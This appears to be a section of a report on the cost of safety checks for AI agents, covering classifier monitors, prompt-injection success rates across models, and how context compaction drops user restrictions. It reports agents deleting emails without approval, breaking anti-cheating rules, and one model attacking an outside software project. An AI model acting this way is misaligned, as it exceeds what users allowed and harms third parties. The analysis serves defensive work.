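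False alarms can matter more than the price of the check. Auto mode's quick first stage would wrongly block about 17 of the 200 actions, while both stages together would block about one. But the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have blocked, which adds about $4 to the expected loss when the harm is $20,000. The second stage is therefore worth having if a false alarm costs more than about 26 cents on average. A retry costs only a few cents in tokens, so the second stage is useful mainly for avoiding false alarms that interrupt someone or leave the agent unable to finish. If the harm is $500,000, the threshold rises to about $6.40, and a company might reasonably prefer the stricter first stage alone. However, these catch rates come from a small sample, and they weight every action equally, regardless of how much harm it would have done.

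OpenAI uses a similar rule for its code-review agent. The expected benefit of a finding should exceed the cost of verifying it and the damage from a false alarm. Because developers bypass slow or noisy checks, OpenAI accepted that the agent would catch somewhat fewer faults.

### What checks cost in practice

The example's price of a dollar or two is realistic. A monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, about 90% of them input. At an assumed $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, checking 200 steps would cost between $1.01 and $1.32. That would add 8% to 10% to the $12.77 cost of the earlier 200-turn run on Claude Opus 5.5.

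Published figures for the share of spending that goes to safety checks vary widely. In *SafeMCP* (2026), a guardrail that runs on a small model accounted for less than 1.5% of estimated token costs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had accounted for as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. The 16% figure is only a rough guide for agents, because OpenAI uses the same kind of reasoning to screen the output of chatbots and image and video generators.

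Checks also take time. *StepGuard* (2026) found that its checker took about 0.6 seconds per tool call, or 7.24% of total task time. At that speed, checking 200 actions would take two minutes, compared with 100 minutes for the person in the example.

Auto mode keeps its computational cost down because most actions never reach the classifier, and few of those that do need its slower second stage. Anthropic notes that both stages read the same input apart from the final instruction, so the second stage takes almost all of its input from the cache. But fewer actions may be able to skip the classifier in future. Tech Policy Press's *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* reports that the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or make financial transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

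On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on individual and team plans for the classifier's tokens. It said it planned to do the same for enterprise and API customers within about a month. Running the classifier still costs Anthropic money, but users on individual and team plans no longer save money by turning it off.

The larger saving is in people's time. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. OpenAI says that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than with manual approval. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which product interrupts people less.

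Anthropic reports that auto mode users on team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode, and people who already ran agents heavily had the most reason to choose it, so we can't tell from the figure how much of the difference auto mode caused. It also doesn't measure whether the extra pull requests were worth having.

### Rare disasters and harm to outsiders

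Expected loss is a good guide for a company that can absorb an occasional bad run. In the example, a company that makes 50 runs has a 9.5% chance of at least one $500,000 loss, and the classifier would reduce that chance to about 1.7%. If one such loss would bankrupt the company, it should pay more for protection than the expected loss alone would justify, as people do when they buy insurance.

The average is also hard to estimate when disasters are rare. Suppose an agent could do $10 million of harm, and a company has made 1,000 runs without an incident. By the earlier rule of thumb (3/*n*), it can conclude only that the chance of one is probably below 0.3% per run. The expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $30,000 per run, so the company can't use the formula to decide how much to spend. It can limit the possible harm without knowing the chance, for example by denying the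 agent access to the live database.

A company also leaves harm to other people out of its calculation. If outsiders bear nine-tenths of the $20,000, the classifier saves the company only about $3 per run instead of $33. A check costing $10 per run would then lose the company money, even though it would be worth having overall. When Mythos 5 attacked an outside software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test, the project's maintainer had no say in how carefully the testers monitored the model.

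### Savings that also reduce risk

Some measures make agents both cheaper and safer. A limit on steps caps both the cost of a run and the number of chances to do harm. On Opus 5.5, the earlier example costs about $0.34 for 10 turns, compared with $4.43 for 100. The limit also removes some capability, which the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed accepted in return for control.

Removing tools an agent doesn't need shortens its context and leaves it fewer ways to do damage. Clear instructions also made runs cheaper in one study described earlier and prevented unauthorised actions in another.

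Stopping or correcting a bad run early saves tokens it would have used later. *SafeMCP* attributes its low total cost mainly to ending hazardous runs early. *MCAIR* (2026) monitors a model's internal activity for signs of unfaithful behaviour and has the agent correct itself, which reduced total token use by 33% with one small model and 21% with another. However, the test concentrated on failures, and the savings would be smaller for an agent that rarely fails.

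### Cheaper models and skipped checks

Cheaper models are sometimes easier to hijack through prompt injection, but not always. Anthropic's July system card includes examples of both. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested models on injections found on real web pages, found that small models were the most susceptible. But in the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5-Nano resisted attacks better than the larger GPT-5. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, except in the first two rows, which give the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts.

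| Test | Smaller or cheaper model | Larger or dearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-5.6 Luna: 43.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Sonnet 5: 5.9% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Computer use | Claude Sonnet 5: 2.25% | Claude Opus 5: 0.54% |
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.31% | Claude Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Browser use | Claude Sonnet 5: 0.93% | Claude Opus 5: 3.70% |
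| Injections found on real web pages | Small models: 4.2% | Large models: 1.2% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |

A weak model may also resist an attack only because it isn't capable of carrying out the attacker's instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* notes that some models failed before producing usable output. In their public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that a model's family and training mattered more to its resistance than its capability did. Within one family, though, the cheaper models did worse. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* gives attack success rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. A company therefore has to test the model it wants to switch to on the kind of work that model will do.

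The formula can convert the difference into dollars. If one run in 1,000 meets an attack that would do $20,000 of damage, each extra percentage point of attack success adds $0.20 to the expected cost of a run. A model that saves $5 a run would still be cheaper overall as long as its attack success rate was less than 25 points higher. If the attack would do $500,000 of damage, a one-point increase would cancel the saving.

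Passing part of a job to another model can introduce a weakness that tests of the main model don't reveal. Anthropic's September system card describes a safety filter that sends some of Claude Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. In one coding test, attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered and never in the 369 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the fallback made no noticeable difference. Anthropic uses the fallback for safety, but a harness that routes work to a cheaper model to save money could have the same problem.

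Turning off reasoning to save tokens also had mixed effects. In the September computer-use test, the success rate of attacks rose from 0.18% to 3.57% on Opus 5 and from 2.25% to 4.86% on Sonnet 5 when reasoning was turned off. But the test had only 14 scenarios, and in one of the coding tests Sonnet 5 did slightly better without reasoning. These figures replace the July card's no-reasoning results, for which a configuration error had left reasoning on.

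There is less evidence on the effects of skipping verification. Lijo's AI checker missed more errors when it checked less, but the software company that doubled its output saw no sudden drop in quality as human review became rarer.

### Restrictions lost in compaction

The clearest conflict between saving money and keeping agents safe comes from compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told to. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user merely told it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary had left out the restriction.

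The agent in that experiment ran on an older open model, but newer models lose restrictions too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Overall, 81% of the instructions survived the first summary made after they were given. That summary lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its files, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation.

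Ordinary performance tests can miss this loss. On long benchmark tasks, Salle and colleagues found that compacting earlier and more often did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on a task with three rules against cheating, summaries across the models tested had dropped about one rule by the first compaction and two by the tenth. Losing the rules didn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

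Shorter summaries save more tokens but omit more rules. When Chen (2026) cut summaries from 300 words to 15 in *Governance Decay*, the share of runs in which agents broke a rule rose from 7% to 28%. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. One model broke rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with another model's. A company that uses a cheap model for summaries should therefore check which instructions the summaries keep.

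*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, suggests that agents lose rules because their context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. It cites a study in which agents that replaced old tool results with placeholders solved as many tasks as agents that summarised, and cost less to run. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that study kept the original request, so neither could lose the rules in it. Wang and colleagues tested a method that keeps only the last five turns and rewrites nothing, and it lost every restriction they had placed at the start of a conversation. Placeholders are probably safe for tool results, as long as the harness keeps the user's messages.

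Keeping restrictions through compaction costs very little. Chen had the harness copy each rule back into the context after compaction, which took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main test. On Opus 5.5, rereading 47 cached tokens for 100 turns costs about a tenth of a cent. Rules in the harness's standing instructions also survived, because compaction didn't change them. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract users' restrictions and kept over 90% of them. But an agent can still disobey a rule it can read. In the email test, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the user repeated the restriction after compaction.
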